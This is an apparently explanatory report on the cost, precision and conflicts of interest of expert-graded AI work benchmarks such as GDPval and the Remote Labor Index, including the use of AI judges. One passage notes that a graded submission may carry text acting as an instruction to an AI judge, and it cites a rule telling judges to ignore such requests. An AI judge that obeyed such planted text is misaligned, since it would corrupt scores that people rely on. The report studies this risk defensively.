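# The cost of expert-graded AI evaluations, and the conflict of interest when developers pay for them

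## What expert-graded benchmarks are and who pays for them

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, so that people can compare AI systems with each other or with humans. Most benchmarks resemble exams and cost very little to score. In 2025 several organisations began publishing a different kind, in which a model receives the sort of request a client or manager would send and produces a finished piece of work, which a professional in that field then judges. The finished work, such as a legal brief, a spreadsheet or a floor plan, is called a *deliverable*, and the professional paid to judge it is an *expert grader*. The main examples are GDPval, from the AI developer OpenAI, and the Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. The grading is slow and expensive, and the company that pays for it is sometimes the company whose product is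 being graded.

### Three ways to score an answer

The cheapest method compares the model's answer with an answer key. The 2025 edition of AIME, an American school mathematics competition, has 30 problems whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a short script can grade them all. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, a methods page from the commercial testing company Artificial Analysis, lists a text-matching pattern that extracts the chosen letter from multiple-choice answers. For free-form answers, it lists an "equality checker", a language model that decides whether a response matches the key.

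A second method, available for software, is to run the work and check the result. In Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark of 70 research workflows, each task has its own tests, which the model's work passes or fails. Other benchmarks inspect the final state of a database after the model has worked on it. Anyone who has the tests can repeat the scoring with only some computing time. But code can pass its tests and still be something nobody wants, so FrontierCode, from the company Cognition, grades on whether the maintainer of a real project would accept the change.

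A slide deck or an engagement ring can't be checked against an answer key or by running code, so an expert grades it. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) report that their graders often weighed structure, style, format, aesthetics and relevance along with correctness. Those qualities decided many of the verdicts. OpenAI's GPT-5 lost to human professionals mainly because of formatting errors, while the Claude, Gemini and Grok models most often lost because they had not followed the instructions.

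A *rubric* is a list of criteria, written in advance for one task, against which a grader marks any answer. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) first tried rubrics for *Remote Labor Index*, but gave them up for this benchmark because a deliverable could meet every criterion and still fall short of professional standards, particularly in design. One of their projects asks for a 3D model of a client's engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows a recent attempt by Claude Fable 5, a model from the developer Anthropic. It looks far better than earlier attempts, but on close inspection the prongs holding the stone are rounded and "low-effort". A jeweller would see that at once, but a rubric would cover it only if its author had foreseen the problem.

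### GDPval, and one task from request to verdict

OpenAI released GDPval, named after gross domestic product, in September 2025. To choose which work to cover, Patwardhan and colleagues began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they selected the occupations with the highest total wages, provided that digital tasks made up at least 60% of the job. This produced 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. The list in OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) includes lawyers, registered nurses, mechanical engineers, concierges and private detectives.

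The people who wrote the tasks had at least four years of experience in their occupation, and 14 on average. They had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz, and fewer than one in ten applicants contributed. They wrote 30 tasks per occupation, or 1,320 in all, and at least three human reviewers checked each one. OpenAI has released five tasks per occupation to the public. The paper's expert-graded scores are based on these 220 tasks, called the "gold subset". The median task in the subset takes a professional five hours.

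The model gets a complete request and one attempt at it. Patwardhan and colleagues left out physical work and tasks that depend on unwritten know-how, proprietary software or conversations with other people. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) also dispute the sampling, calling it a mistake to choose fields by their share of GDP, since AI affects some fields far more than others. Their own benchmark leaves out government and real estate and covers fields such as chip design, biology and quantitative trading.

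Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* reproduces in full one of the open tasks for audio and video technicians. The model must act as sound technician for a touring band and draw a stage plot, a one-page diagram sent ahead to show each venue's crew where everyone stands and what to connect. The band has five members. Two lead singers wear in-ear monitors, so each of their microphone signals must split between the earpiece and the mixing desk. The drummer also sings but has no earpiece, and needs a floor loudspeaker, or wedge, at about the ten o'clock position. The bass player also plays accordion and acoustic guitar, each with its own connection box, and likes to have a microphone for banter. The stage plot must be a landscape PDF with the front of the stage at the bottom, icons for the equipment, numbered lists of inputs and outputs across the top, and the wedges numbered counterclockwise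 from stage right.

A checklist could catch some mistakes. Stage right means the performers' right as they face the audience, so on this page the bass player belongs on the left, and a plot that puts the bass on the right is wrong. Other faults are hard to list beforehand, such as icons too small to read, labels that overlap, or a layout that a stagehand in an unfamiliar building can't take in at a glance. These faults matter because a stage plot is mainly meant to be read at a glance.

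The grader, who is from the same occupation, receives the request and two or more unlabelled deliverables, one made by the technician who wrote the task and the rest by AI models. The grader ranks them, decides whether each AI deliverable is better than, as good as or worse than the human one, and writes a justification. Each comparison takes over an hour on average. Judging which of two deliverables is better, or whether they tie, is called a *pairwise comparison*. The *win-or-tie rate* is the share of comparisons in which the AI's deliverable is judged at least as good as the professional's. In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, had the highest rate, at 47.6%. By February 2026 the top score was 74%, for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI.

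A model can lose to a human on GDPval and still produce usable work. Patwardhan and colleagues asked more experts to rate the deliverables with which GPT-5 had lost, and the most common rating was "acceptable but subpar".

### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index followed in October 2025. It came from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, which sells data and expert labour to AI developers. GDPval uses tasks devised for the benchmark, whereas most projects in the Index are jobs that freelancers had already done. Mazeika and colleagues recruited 358 freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, and paid them an average of $41 for each sample of past work. They added some projects from elsewhere, discarded the unsuitable ones and kept 240. Each project consists of the brief, the input files and the deliverable that the professional made.

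The projects are larger than GDPval's. The median project took a human 11.5 hours, and the mean is 28.9 hours because a few took more than 100. The whole set is worth $143,991 at the prices the freelancers reported. Much of the work is video, 3D modelling, graphic design, audio, architecture and game development, whereas GDPval leans towards research and writing. Ten projects are public, and the other 230 are kept private so that they stay out of developers' training data.

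The choice of projects affects this score too. The set covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded jobs that involve talking to the client or working in a team, and deliverables that a web browser cannot display. They also dropped content writing because they judged that AI could already do many such projects and that including them would yield little information. Leaving out content writing lowers the score, so it does not measure the share of all freelance work that AI can do.

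The graders also answer a different question from GDPval's. They see the human deliverable, marked as the reference, and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work, at least as good as the reference. They therefore know which deliverable the AI produced, which GDPval's procedure tries to prevent. Three graders judge each project, and the majority decides. The *automation rate* is the share of projects that pass. The best system at launch, an agent called Manus, reached 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by mid-2026.

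GDPval and the Index thus give very different impressions of how well AI does at work. Much of the gap probably comes from the Index using harder multimedia projects and leaving out categories that AI had already mastered.

### Who pays, and what they stand to gain

OpenAI designed GDPval, recruited the experts and published its own models' scores beside those of its competitors. This is a *self-run evaluation*, in which a developer designs, runs or scores a test of its own system. In a *sponsored evaluation*, a developer pays an outside body to build or run a test that covers its systems. For example, Epoch AI built FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems, with OpenAI's money.

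Firms that supply expert labour are involved in many of these tests. Scale AI's research arm, Scale Labs, does the manual grading for the Remote Labor Index. Mercor, which recruits professionals to work on AI projects, publishes its own benchmarks in law, consulting, accounting and other fields, and its *APEX Benchmarks* credits the tasks to "Mercor experts and leading industry partners". Such firms are not always identified. Patwardhan and colleagues, for example, thank their "vendor partners" without naming them.

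Nonprofits such as the Center for AI Safety and Epoch AI build and review benchmarks with money from donors, grants or commissions. Government bodies, including Britain's AI Security Institute, test models at public expense, but their main concern is dangerous capabilities and security, not the quality of work such as a stage plot. Commercial testers fill part of the gap. Artificial Analysis runs dozens of benchmarks, including the open GDPval tasks. Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* advertises "Independent Evaluation, Unbiased Benchmarks", and the company runs all its own evaluations. Even when a tester runs every evaluation itself, a careful reader would still want to know who its customers are.

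A *conflict of interest* is a circumstance that could bias someone's judgement, such as a financial stake in the outcome. Saying that a person or organisation has one does not accuse them of distorting a result. Proof of bias has to come from other evidence, such as a flaw in the design or a different score when somebody else repeats the test. OpenAI had a conflict of interest when it published GDPval, because it sells GPT-5. It also published a result that put a competitor's model first, which is evidence against crude favouritism, but it still has a conflict of interest each time it grades a new model.

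The organisations behind a benchmark may not all want high scores. A supplier of expert labour may benefit from low scores, since a developer whose models fail at professional work has a reason to buy more expert time. A nonprofit that warns about the risks of AI may prefer a finding that policymakers will notice. These are guesses about incentives, and nothing in the published record of either benchmark shows that such incentives affected a score.

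The conflict of interest is hard to escape because checking a score independently can be expensive. Someone who doubts a score on AIME can buy access to the model and run 30 problems in an afternoon. To check a GDPval score in the same way, they would have to hire professionals from 44 occupations. Patwardhan and colleagues list cost among the limitations of their work, and Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes manual grading as "time-consuming and expensive", which makes it difficult to test new systems often. Cheaper repeats measure something different. In the Artificial Analysis version of GDPval that Brand and Burnham examined, an AI model compared the models' outputs only with each other, so the scores could not show how any of them compared with a professional. Few organisations can afford a full repeat, and those few include the AI developers and the firms that sell them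 expert labour, which have a commercial interest in the score.

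## Budgeting the grading: hours, money and precision

Five numbers determine how long experts must spend grading a benchmark:

hours = models × tasks × samples per task × graders per sample × hours per judgement

A *sample* is one attempt by a model at a task. The same model produces different work each time it runs, so designers often take several samples. The five numbers are multiplied together, so doubling any one doubles the bill. The equation covers only grading. Writing the tasks, training the graders and building software to display the files cost extra, but most of these costs are paid once per benchmark rather than once per model.

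### A budget for GDPval

For each of the 220 open GDPval tasks, Patwardhan and colleagues took three samples from each model and gave each sample to three experts. That makes 220 × 3 × 3 = 1,980 comparisons per model. At an hour each, grading one model takes about 2,000 hours, roughly a year's work for a full-time employee. The main results cover seven models, so grading them all would take one employee almost seven years.

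An hour per comparison is a low estimate. In a separate cost analysis, Patwardhan and colleagues put the average review at 109 minutes, which would bring the total to about 3,600 hours per model. But that average counts only the first time each expert graded a question. An expert who has already read the request and its reference files can presumably judge the next deliverable faster. Ranking also saves time, because a grader who ranks one human deliverable and three AI ones in a single sitting reads the request once and produces three comparisons. So 2,000 hours is a reasonable working figure, though the real total could be much higher or lower.

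OpenAI did not publish the graders' pay, but Patwardhan and colleagues value each task by multiplying its estimated working time by the median US wage for the occupation. The mean is $398 for 9.5 hours, or about $42 an hour. At that rate, grading one model costs about $83,000. In their cost analysis, they price the 109-minute review at $86, also using median wages, which raises the cost per model to about $170,000. They add that median wages probably understate the cost of people whom OpenAI chose for their experience.

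### What experts charge

Companies that hire professionals for AI work pay more than $42 an hour on average. Fortune (2026) found an average rate of $86 an hour on the website of Mercor, a recruitment firm, whose advertisements ranged from $10 for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts. Mercor now gives its average contracted rate as $90. *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers' workload* (El Chmouri, 2025) reports that OpenAI paid more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour, though they were writing prompts and building financial models to train its AI rather than grading GDPval.

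Pay varies very widely around these averages. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares advertised pay across hiring platforms. On 4 December 2026, the median advertised rate for law, medicine and finance roles open to US residents was $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. The advertisements cover many kinds of work and show what platforms offer, not what anyone earned, so they don't establish the price of a GDPval grader. But the range is wide enough that a budget should start from a quote for the particular profession.

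The table applies three of these rates to GDPval. A round $100 an hour would give $198,000 for the 1,980 comparisons.

| Hourly rate | 220 tasks, 1 hour per comparison | 220 tasks, 109 minutes per comparison | All 1,320 tasks, 1 hour per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| $42 (median wages) | $83,000 | $151,000 | $499,000 |
| $90 (Mercor's average) | $178,000 | $324,000 | $1.07 million |
| $150 (former bankers) | $297,000 | $540,000 | $1.78 million |

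The last column keeps three samples and three graders, which makes 11,880 comparisons. All of these figures are for one model. At $90 an hour, grading the seven models in the original results would cost about $1.2 million, before any margin for the firm that supplies the experts.

Grading a single model on GDPval takes about as many person-hours as building all of *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of financial spreadsheets. That benchmark took about 2,095 person-hours to build, including the tasks, the marking criteria and an automated judge.

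### A smaller bill for the Remote Labor Index

Graders for the Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al.) took 11.4 minutes on average to decide whether a client would accept the AI's work. If three graders judge one sample from each of the 240 projects, they make 720 judgements, which take about 137 hours per model. That is an upper figure because some projects needed only two graders to reach a majority. Two graders on every project would take 91 hours. At $90 an hour, 137 hours would cost about $12,000.

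GDPval therefore needs at least 14 times as many hours per model. Part of the difference is that GDPval has 1,980 judgements and the Index has 720. The rest is that each judgement is faster on the Index, even though its projects are larger. A first review on GDPval takes about a fifth as long as the professional took to do the work, while the mean judgement on the Index takes less than 1% of the mean project time.

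Mazeika and colleagues asked graders to spend no more than 20 minutes on a project. Graders had only three options (unacceptable, acceptable, or better than the reference) and were told to stop and fail a project as soon as they found a flaw that made it unusable. At launch, almost 18% of the AI deliverables had corrupted files and about 36% were incomplete. Such flaws can be quick to spot, as when a client asks for an eight-minute video and receives eight seconds.

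Comparing models with each other takes far more grading time than comparing each one with the same human deliverable, because M models form M(M − 1)/2 pairs. Seven systems make 21 pairs, and the 15 entries now on the leaderboard at Scale Labs make 105. The Index's graders took 17.4 minutes on average to judge two AI deliverables against each other, so having three graders compare one pair on all 240 projects would take 209 hours. All 105 pairs would need about 22,000 hours, against roughly 2,050 hours for comparing the 15 entries with the human work. Mazeika and colleagues avoided most of this grading by comparing each pair on a sample of projects, at least 10 and typically 25, and fitting a statistical model that places all the systems on one scale.

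*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) also reports its grading hours, in this case for university mathematics. It recruited 48 people with PhD-level training to grade proofs that five AI models had written for 272 problems. Two experts graded each problem's solutions where possible, and a third settled disagreements. Graders gave each proof one of six scores, justified the score and marked where the errors were. The work took more than 1,000 hours, or more than 200 per model.

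| Benchmark | Judgements per model | Minutes per judgement | Hours per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 1,980 | 60–109 | 2,000–3,600 |
| QEDBench | about 540 | about 22 | at least 200 |
| Remote Labor Index | 480–720 | 11.4 | 91–137 |

### How often experts agree

Quick verdicts are a saving only if they are reliable. The usual check is the *agreement rate*, which is how often two graders give the same verdict on the same deliverable. Mazeika and colleagues report 94.4% for the Index's accept-or-reject judgements, and Patwardhan and colleagues report 70.8% for GDPval. The two percentages measure different things, so they don't show that the Index's 11-minute verdicts are more reliable than GDPval's hour-long ones.

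GDPval scores a verdict as 1 if the grader prefers the AI's deliverable, 0 if the grader prefers the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two graders is 1 minus the difference between their scores, so identical verdicts score 1, opposite verdicts score 0, and a tie against a win scores 0.5. Two graders choosing at random among the three verdicts would average about 56% agreement.

The Index's 94.4% agreement was measured when graders were rejecting almost everything. Two graders who each independently accepted a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time (0.975² + 0.025²). The 94.4% is therefore weak evidence that graders can recognise the rare deliverable that deserves to pass.

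Mazeika and colleagues' own audits are better evidence. They rechecked every acceptance, and two of them regraded a deliverable from each of 50 random projects and found none that the graders had wrongly rejected. But finding no errors in a sample of 50 only rules out, with 95% confidence, an error rate above 5.8%. The best automation rate at the time was 2.5%, so the true automation rate could still be a few times higher.

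A third figure, 56.9%, comes from the Index's comparisons between two AI deliverables. It counts only exact matches among three verdicts, where chance gives 33%, so it looks poor beside 94.4%. One grader preferred the first deliverable while another preferred the second only 5.9% of the time. If the remaining disagreements earn half credit, as under GDPval's formula, agreement rises to about 75%, slightly above GDPval's 70.8%. Anyone comparing agreement rates across benchmarks needs the formula and the share of each verdict, and many summaries omit both.

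At around 70% agreement between graders, one verdict on one deliverable means little. When more experts rated the deliverables on which GPT-5 had lost to the human, they preferred the model's work in 23% of ratings. A benchmark relies on such errors averaging out over many tasks.

### What the hours buy

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applies standard survey statistics to AI tests. It treats the tasks as a random draw from a much larger pool of similar tasks and estimates how far the score might move with a different draw. For a score p on n tasks with one yes-or-no verdict each, the standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that. With 220 tasks and a score of 50%, the margin is ±6.6 percentage points. A model that matches professionals on half the tasks in the larger pool could easily score 45% or 55% on those 220.

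The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks. Reaching ±3.3 points would require 880 tasks, and using all 1,320 GDPval tasks would give ±2.7 points.

GDPval has nine comparisons per task, so its margin is narrower than ±6.6, but nine verdicts on one stage plot don't tell you as much as verdicts on nine different tasks. If the stage plot happens to suit the model, all nine benefit. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, set out the arithmetic. They wrote it for AI judges, but it works for people as well. With n tasks, s samples per task and g graders per sample, the random part of the variance of the average score is:

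variance = task variance/n + sample variance/(n × s) + grader variance/(n × s × g)

*Variance* here is the square of the standard error. Task variance reflects how much harder some tasks are for the model than others, sample variance reflects how much its attempts at one task differ, and grader variance reflects how much graders differ over one attempt. Adding graders shrinks only the grader term, while adding samples shrinks both the sample and grader terms. Adding tasks shrinks all three, because the number of tasks, n, appears in every denominator.

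In Miller's example, the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Compared with one attempt per question, two attempts cut the variance by a third and six cut it by five-ninths. More attempts can never cut it by more than two-thirds, because they don't reduce the variance that comes from which questions were chosen for the test.

GDPval's agreement rate allows a rough version of this calculation for expert grading. If we ignore ties, 70.8% agreement means two graders disagree on 29.2% of deliverables. For yes-or-no verdicts, the grader variance is half the disagreement rate, or 0.146. The total variance of one verdict at a 50% score is 0.25, so grader disagreement would account for more than half of it, leaving 0.104 for tasks and samples together. The table assumes that tasks and samples contribute equally to this remainder and that each comparison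 takes an hour.

| Design | Grading hours | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 220 tasks, 1 sample, 1 grader | 220 | ±6.6 |
| 220 tasks, 1 sample, 9 graders | 1,980 | ±4.6 |
| 220 tasks, 3 samples, 3 graders (GDPval) | 1,980 | ±3.9 |
| 1,320 tasks, 1 sample, 1 grader | 1,320 | ±2.7 |
| 1,980 tasks, 1 sample, 1 grader | 1,980 | ±2.2 |

On these assumptions, one verdict on each of GDPval's 1,320 tasks would give a more precise result than nine verdicts on 220 of them, in two-thirds of the hours. With only 220 tasks, even unlimited samples and graders would leave a margin of ±3.0. A different split between tasks and samples would change only one margin in the table, the one for GDPval's own design, which would stay between ±3.0 and ±4.6. A tester would still want two or three graders on some tasks, because agreement between graders can't be measured otherwise.

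The comparison flatters large task sets in one respect, because somebody has to make the tasks. Suppose that producing a task takes c hours, that M models will eventually take the test, and that a judgement takes h hours. With one sample per task, the most efficient number of graders is the square root of:

(grader variance ÷ all other variance) × c/(M × h)

If a new task takes 9.5 hours to make and a judgement takes one hour, a test of a single model should use three or four graders per deliverable. A test of ten models should use about one, with the money saved spent on more tasks. Cheap tasks also favour using fewer graders and more tasks. The 550 samples of past work that Mazeika and colleagues first collected cost about $23,000, at $41 each, which is less than the cost of grading two models at $90 an hour.

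Research on human ratings mostly supports spending on more items rather than more ratings per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that, with the same annotation budget, rating each document once consistently gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) attributes about 80% of the score variance it measured on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with no graders, to items, so repeating the same questions gains little there too.

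*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), however, found that up to 100 ratings per item sometimes gave more reproducible results than fewer ratings on more items, depending on the metric. Collecting many ratings per item makes most sense when the goal is to measure how much opinions vary, as with judgements of whether a comment is toxic. A client commissioning a floor plan usually wants to know whether it is acceptable, rather than how much graders disagree. Design work in general falls somewhere between these two cases. A tester who is unsure how many ratings to collect can run a small pilot with several graders per deliverable and estimate the three variances before spending the rest of the budget.

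### Reading small differences between models

If two models each score near 50% on the same 220 tasks with single verdicts, the margin on the difference between their scores is about ±9.3 points when the scores are treated as independent. But if the models tend to fail the same tasks, some of the random variation in the difference cancels out. Miller therefore recommends subtracting the scores task by task before calculating the margin. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' scores, this reduces the margin to ±6.6 points at no extra grading cost.

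Miller also warns that related questions can make the naive standard error too small. On one reading test with several questions per passage, the correct standard error was three times as large. GDPval has five open tasks per occupation, and the same specialists may write and grade them. If a model does unusually well or badly on a whole occupation, the 220 tasks provide less information than 220 unrelated ones would, and all the margins above are too narrow.

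Scale Labs publishes no confidence interval for the automation rate, but a reader can estimate one. The published scores fit multiples of 1/240, so the ten public projects appear to count towards them. Claude Fable 5's score of 15.8% represents 38 projects, with a margin of error of about ±4.6 points. Its lead of 7.5 points over Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.8 is probably real, since the margin on that difference is ±5.8 even without pairing results task by task. Opus 4.8 leads OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by 2.1 points, or five projects, with a margin of ±4.6, so their order could easily reverse on another set of projects. At launch, four projects separated the best of the six systems from the worst.

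### When a few people grade everything

The three-term formula assumes that graders' quirks average out, which is true only if there are many graders. If three people grade every task and one of them is unusually strict, that strictness affects the whole score, and adding tasks won't reduce the effect. Zhu and colleagues add a fourth term for this, which shrinks only as more graders are used from the available panel.

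The choice of judge can add much more variance than all other sources combined. When a single AI judge scored GPT-5.2 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations, the choice of judge contributed 0.339 to the variance and everything else together contributed about 0.016. Doubling the number of questions would have reduced the total variance by about 2%.

Human panels can be just as lopsided. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three annotators judged emojis that language models had chosen for 290 sentences. The choice of model explained 0.7% of the variation in ratings, and differences between the annotators explained 22%. Claude 3 Haiku ranked third overall, but dropping one annotator put it first and dropping another put it last. Reaching the conventional threshold for a reliable score would have taken 27 annotators, and with those three, no number of sentences would have been enough.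 Judging emojis depends more on taste than judging balance sheets does, so the problem is probably milder for most professional work, though perhaps not for graphic design.

GDPval is partly protected from harsh graders because each occupation has its own experts. A harsh nurse can affect only the nursing tasks, about 2% of the open set. A benchmark in a single field, with five or six graders, is more exposed. Zhu and colleagues recommend shuffling the tasks and assigning them to graders in rotation, so that everyone judges an equal share of each model's work. This costs no more than using one grader throughout. In their MT-Bench experiment, with five judgements per question, a single judge disagreed with the full panel about the top model in 51% of trials, and rotation reduced that to 20%.

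Rotation can't remove a bias that the whole panel shares. Accounting realistically for individual raters' habits raised the budget needed for a significant result in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), which tracked how each rater behaved across items. For one metric on a set of safety ratings, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100.

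### Why the bill grows as models improve

Graders could reach verdicts in 11 minutes because AI deliverables often had glaring errors. Mazeika and colleagues warned in 2025 that judgements would take longer, and graders would agree less, as the work came closer to the professional standard. They suggested using more experienced graders and giving them more time, both of which cost money. If all 720 judgements took the full 20 minutes, grading one model would take 240 hours. At GDPval's 109 minutes per judgement, it would take about 1,300 hours.

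In GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues found that experts agreed most about the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell from the human deliverable. By 2026, the Center for AI Safety was describing the Index as increasingly expensive to score, which gave the Center a reason to try an AI judge in place of human graders.

The margin of error also grows as scores rise toward 50%, where a yes-or-no score is most uncertain. On 240 projects, the margin is about ±2.0 points at a score of 2.5%, ±4.6 at 15.8% and ±6.3 at 50%. Keeping the original ±2.0 at Claude Fable 5's score of 15.8% would take about 1,300 projects. There are also more acceptances to audit, since 38 projects passed for Fable 5, compared with six for the best system at launch.

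Running the models used to cost very little compared with paying the experts. When the Index launched, an AI deliverable cost $2.34 on average, or about $560 for the whole set. The Center for AI Safety now allows up to $50 per project, and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run for the same amount of text. Across 240 projects, those limits total $12,000 and $36,000. Actual spending could be lower, but for the most expensive models, computing may now cost as much as the experts. Taking three samples per task would triple the computing cost.

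### Scarce graders, late results and imperfect blinding

Some expert grading is hard to get no matter how much a tester can pay. Gonzalez and colleagues assigned mathematicians only to problems in fields where they had published, which rules out most mathematicians for any given proof. GDPval requires 45 comparisons per model in each of 44 occupations. That is manageable for lawyers or accountants, but a benchmark on chip design or rare diseases would draw on a small pool of experts, many of whom already have demanding jobs. If a tester fills the gaps with less experienced graders, the verdicts get worse even though the budgeted hours stay the same.

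Grading also takes calendar time. Twenty experts who each give 20 hours a week would need about five weeks to grade one model on GDPval, if the right specialists are free when their tasks come up. Models change faster than experts can grade them. The agent Manus produced most of its Remote Labor Index deliverables in June 2025, and the results appeared in October. In QEDBench, newer versions of some of the tested models came out after the human grading had begun. A company choosing a model for next month may find expert-graded scores only for products it would no longer buy.

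*Blinding* means hiding from graders who produced the work they are judging. For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the filenames but left the style and content alone, because changing them would have changed the work being tested. They acknowledge that experts may still have guessed the source, since OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself as Grok.

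A grader who recognises AI work may mark it down on principle, or may favour the model they use every day. These reactions mostly add noise if they go both ways, but if most graders lean the same way, they shift the score by an amount that none of the margins above include. Hiring more of the same people then makes the biased score look more precise. An inexpensive check is to ask graders, after each verdict, which deliverable they think came from an AI, and then compare the verdicts of those who guessed correctly with the rest.

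## Replacing experts with a model grader and checking the replacement

Grading one model on GDPval takes about 2,000 hours of expert time, so testers have a reason to automate the grading. A *model grader*, also called an automated grader or LLM judge, is an AI model that judges deliverables in place of a person. OpenAI built one for GDPval, and the Center for AI Safety built one for the Remote Labor Index. Both organisations compared their graders with human graders and decided they still needed humans. Artificial Analysis uses only model graders for its version of GDPval.

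### From files to a verdict

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes GDPval-AA, which uses the 220 open GDPval tasks. Each judgement compares two models' deliverables for the same task. For example, two models might each produce a PDF of the touring band's stage plot.

Software first converts PDFs, Word documents, slides and spreadsheets, including those in zip archives, into text and images that the judge can read. The judge receives the stage plot as both the words on the page and a picture of the layout. The text is enough to check that the accordion has its own connection box, but checking whether two labels overlap requires the picture.

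The judge then receives a prompt with the original request, all the reference files and both converted submissions, and decides which submission responds better to the task. One risk is that a submission may contain text that works as an instruction to the judge. For a separate legal benchmark, Harvey LAB-AA, Artificial Analysis tells its judges to treat the work as material to evaluate and to ignore any request in it for a different verdict.

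The prompt labels the two deliverables Submission A and Submission B, in random order, and omits the models' names. Language models can favour an answer because of its position. Random order spreads that benefit evenly, though the bias remains. A grader that always chose A would give every model a win rate of about 50%, so its bias would add noise to the results without helping any one developer.

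Finally, Artificial Analysis turns the verdicts into ratings, counting a tie as half a win for each side. It first gives each model a varied set of opponents, then focuses on pairs with similar ratings, because a match between a strong model and a weak one provides little information. The Bradley–Terry method gives each model a strength so that the gap between two strengths predicts how often one model beats the other. On the usual Elo scale, also used in chess, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. Only the gaps have meaning, so Artificial Analysis fixes one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1,600 and rates the others relative to it. As in the version that Brand and Burnham examined, the matches include no human deliverables.

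Version 2 of GDPval-AA gave the tested models more software to work with. The current version, 2.1, changed only the ratings. It introduced the DeepSeek anchor and Crowd-BT, a variant of Bradley–Terry that allows for judges who sometimes pick the wrong side. If a judge picks the wrong side 10% of the time, a model that should win 75% of its matches will win only 70%. Correcting for this widens the model's lead from about 147 to 191 points. The change largely preserved the order of the models but moved their scores, so ratings from version 2 can't be compared with those from version 2.1. Artificial Analysis removed GDPval-AA from its Intelligence Index, a combined score for each model, in version 5.0 of the Index.

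OpenAI's grader works more like GDPval's experts, because it compares an AI deliverable with the professional's. Patwardhan and colleagues based it on GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting. The grader has no internet access, can run only Python code and handles sounds other than speech poorly. Because of such limits, the researchers marked 12 of the 220 open tasks as ungradable, including three software tasks that need other programming languages. The grader also lacks some of the fonts that professionals used, so their documents may look different to it than they would to a client, which could bias the comparison against the professionals.

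### Agreement with experts

The first check is how often the model grader and an expert give the same verdict. Patwardhan and colleagues used the same formula for this as for two experts:

agreement = the average of 1 − |H − A|

H is the expert's score for a deliverable and A is the model grader's, both on the 0 to 1 scale described earlier. The grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. Both figures exclude the 12 ungradable tasks.

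The five-point gap is larger than it sounds because much of each figure is agreement that would occur by chance. Chance agreement is 55.6% if graders choose randomly among the three verdicts, or 50% if they choose randomly but never declare a tie. The usual correction for chance is (agreement − chance) ÷ (1 − chance), which gives 0% for random verdicts and 100% for perfect agreement.

| Assumed chance agreement | Two experts | Expert and model grader | Model grader's share of the experts' figure |
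|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no ties) | 42% | 31% | about three-quarters |
| 55.6% (three equally likely verdicts) | 34% | 23% | about two-thirds |

The model grader therefore loses between a quarter and a third of the agreement that experts achieve beyond chance. Cohen's kappa is a standard statistic that adjusts for chance agreement. Patwardhan and colleagues considered it less suitable for scores that include half-points, though weighted kappa can handle them.

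Agreement rates also give a rough error rate if we assume that every task has one correct verdict, there are no ties and graders make mistakes independently. Two experts who are each right with probability q will agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². For that to equal 70.8%, each expert must be right about 82% of the time. The model grader agrees with experts 65.7% of the time, which implies that it is wrong on about 26% of deliverables, compared with 18% for an expert. On the same assumptions, a perfect grader would agree with a single expert about 82% of the time, so a model grader could agree with experts more often than the 70.8% rate at which they agree with each other.

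A model grader's average agreement with experts can hide poor agreement on the models that matter most. The GDPval grader agreed with experts most often about the least capable models, but lopsided verdicts raise chance agreement there, as they did for the Remote Labor Index. Experts preferred GPT-4o's work to the human's in only 12.5% of comparisons. Two graders who each picked GPT-4o's work at random at that rate would agree about 78% of the time, ignoring ties. A tester who plans to use a model grader on upcoming models should check its agreement with experts on the strongest current ones.

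Measuring how often the model grader agrees with experts also costs money. Estimating an agreement rate near 70% to within five points takes about 320 deliverables, each with an expert verdict. At the earlier figures of one hour per comparison and $90 an hour, those verdicts cost about $29,000. Adding a second verdict on each, to measure how often experts agree with each other, would double the cost. Even then, it would be much less than the $178,000 for grading one model in full, but the saving depends on the check remaining valid for new models.

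### When the scores are too high

A grader can agree with experts fairly often and still give every model too high a score if most of its mistakes are in the models' favor. The clearest example is the Center for AI Safety's July 2026 test of an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index.

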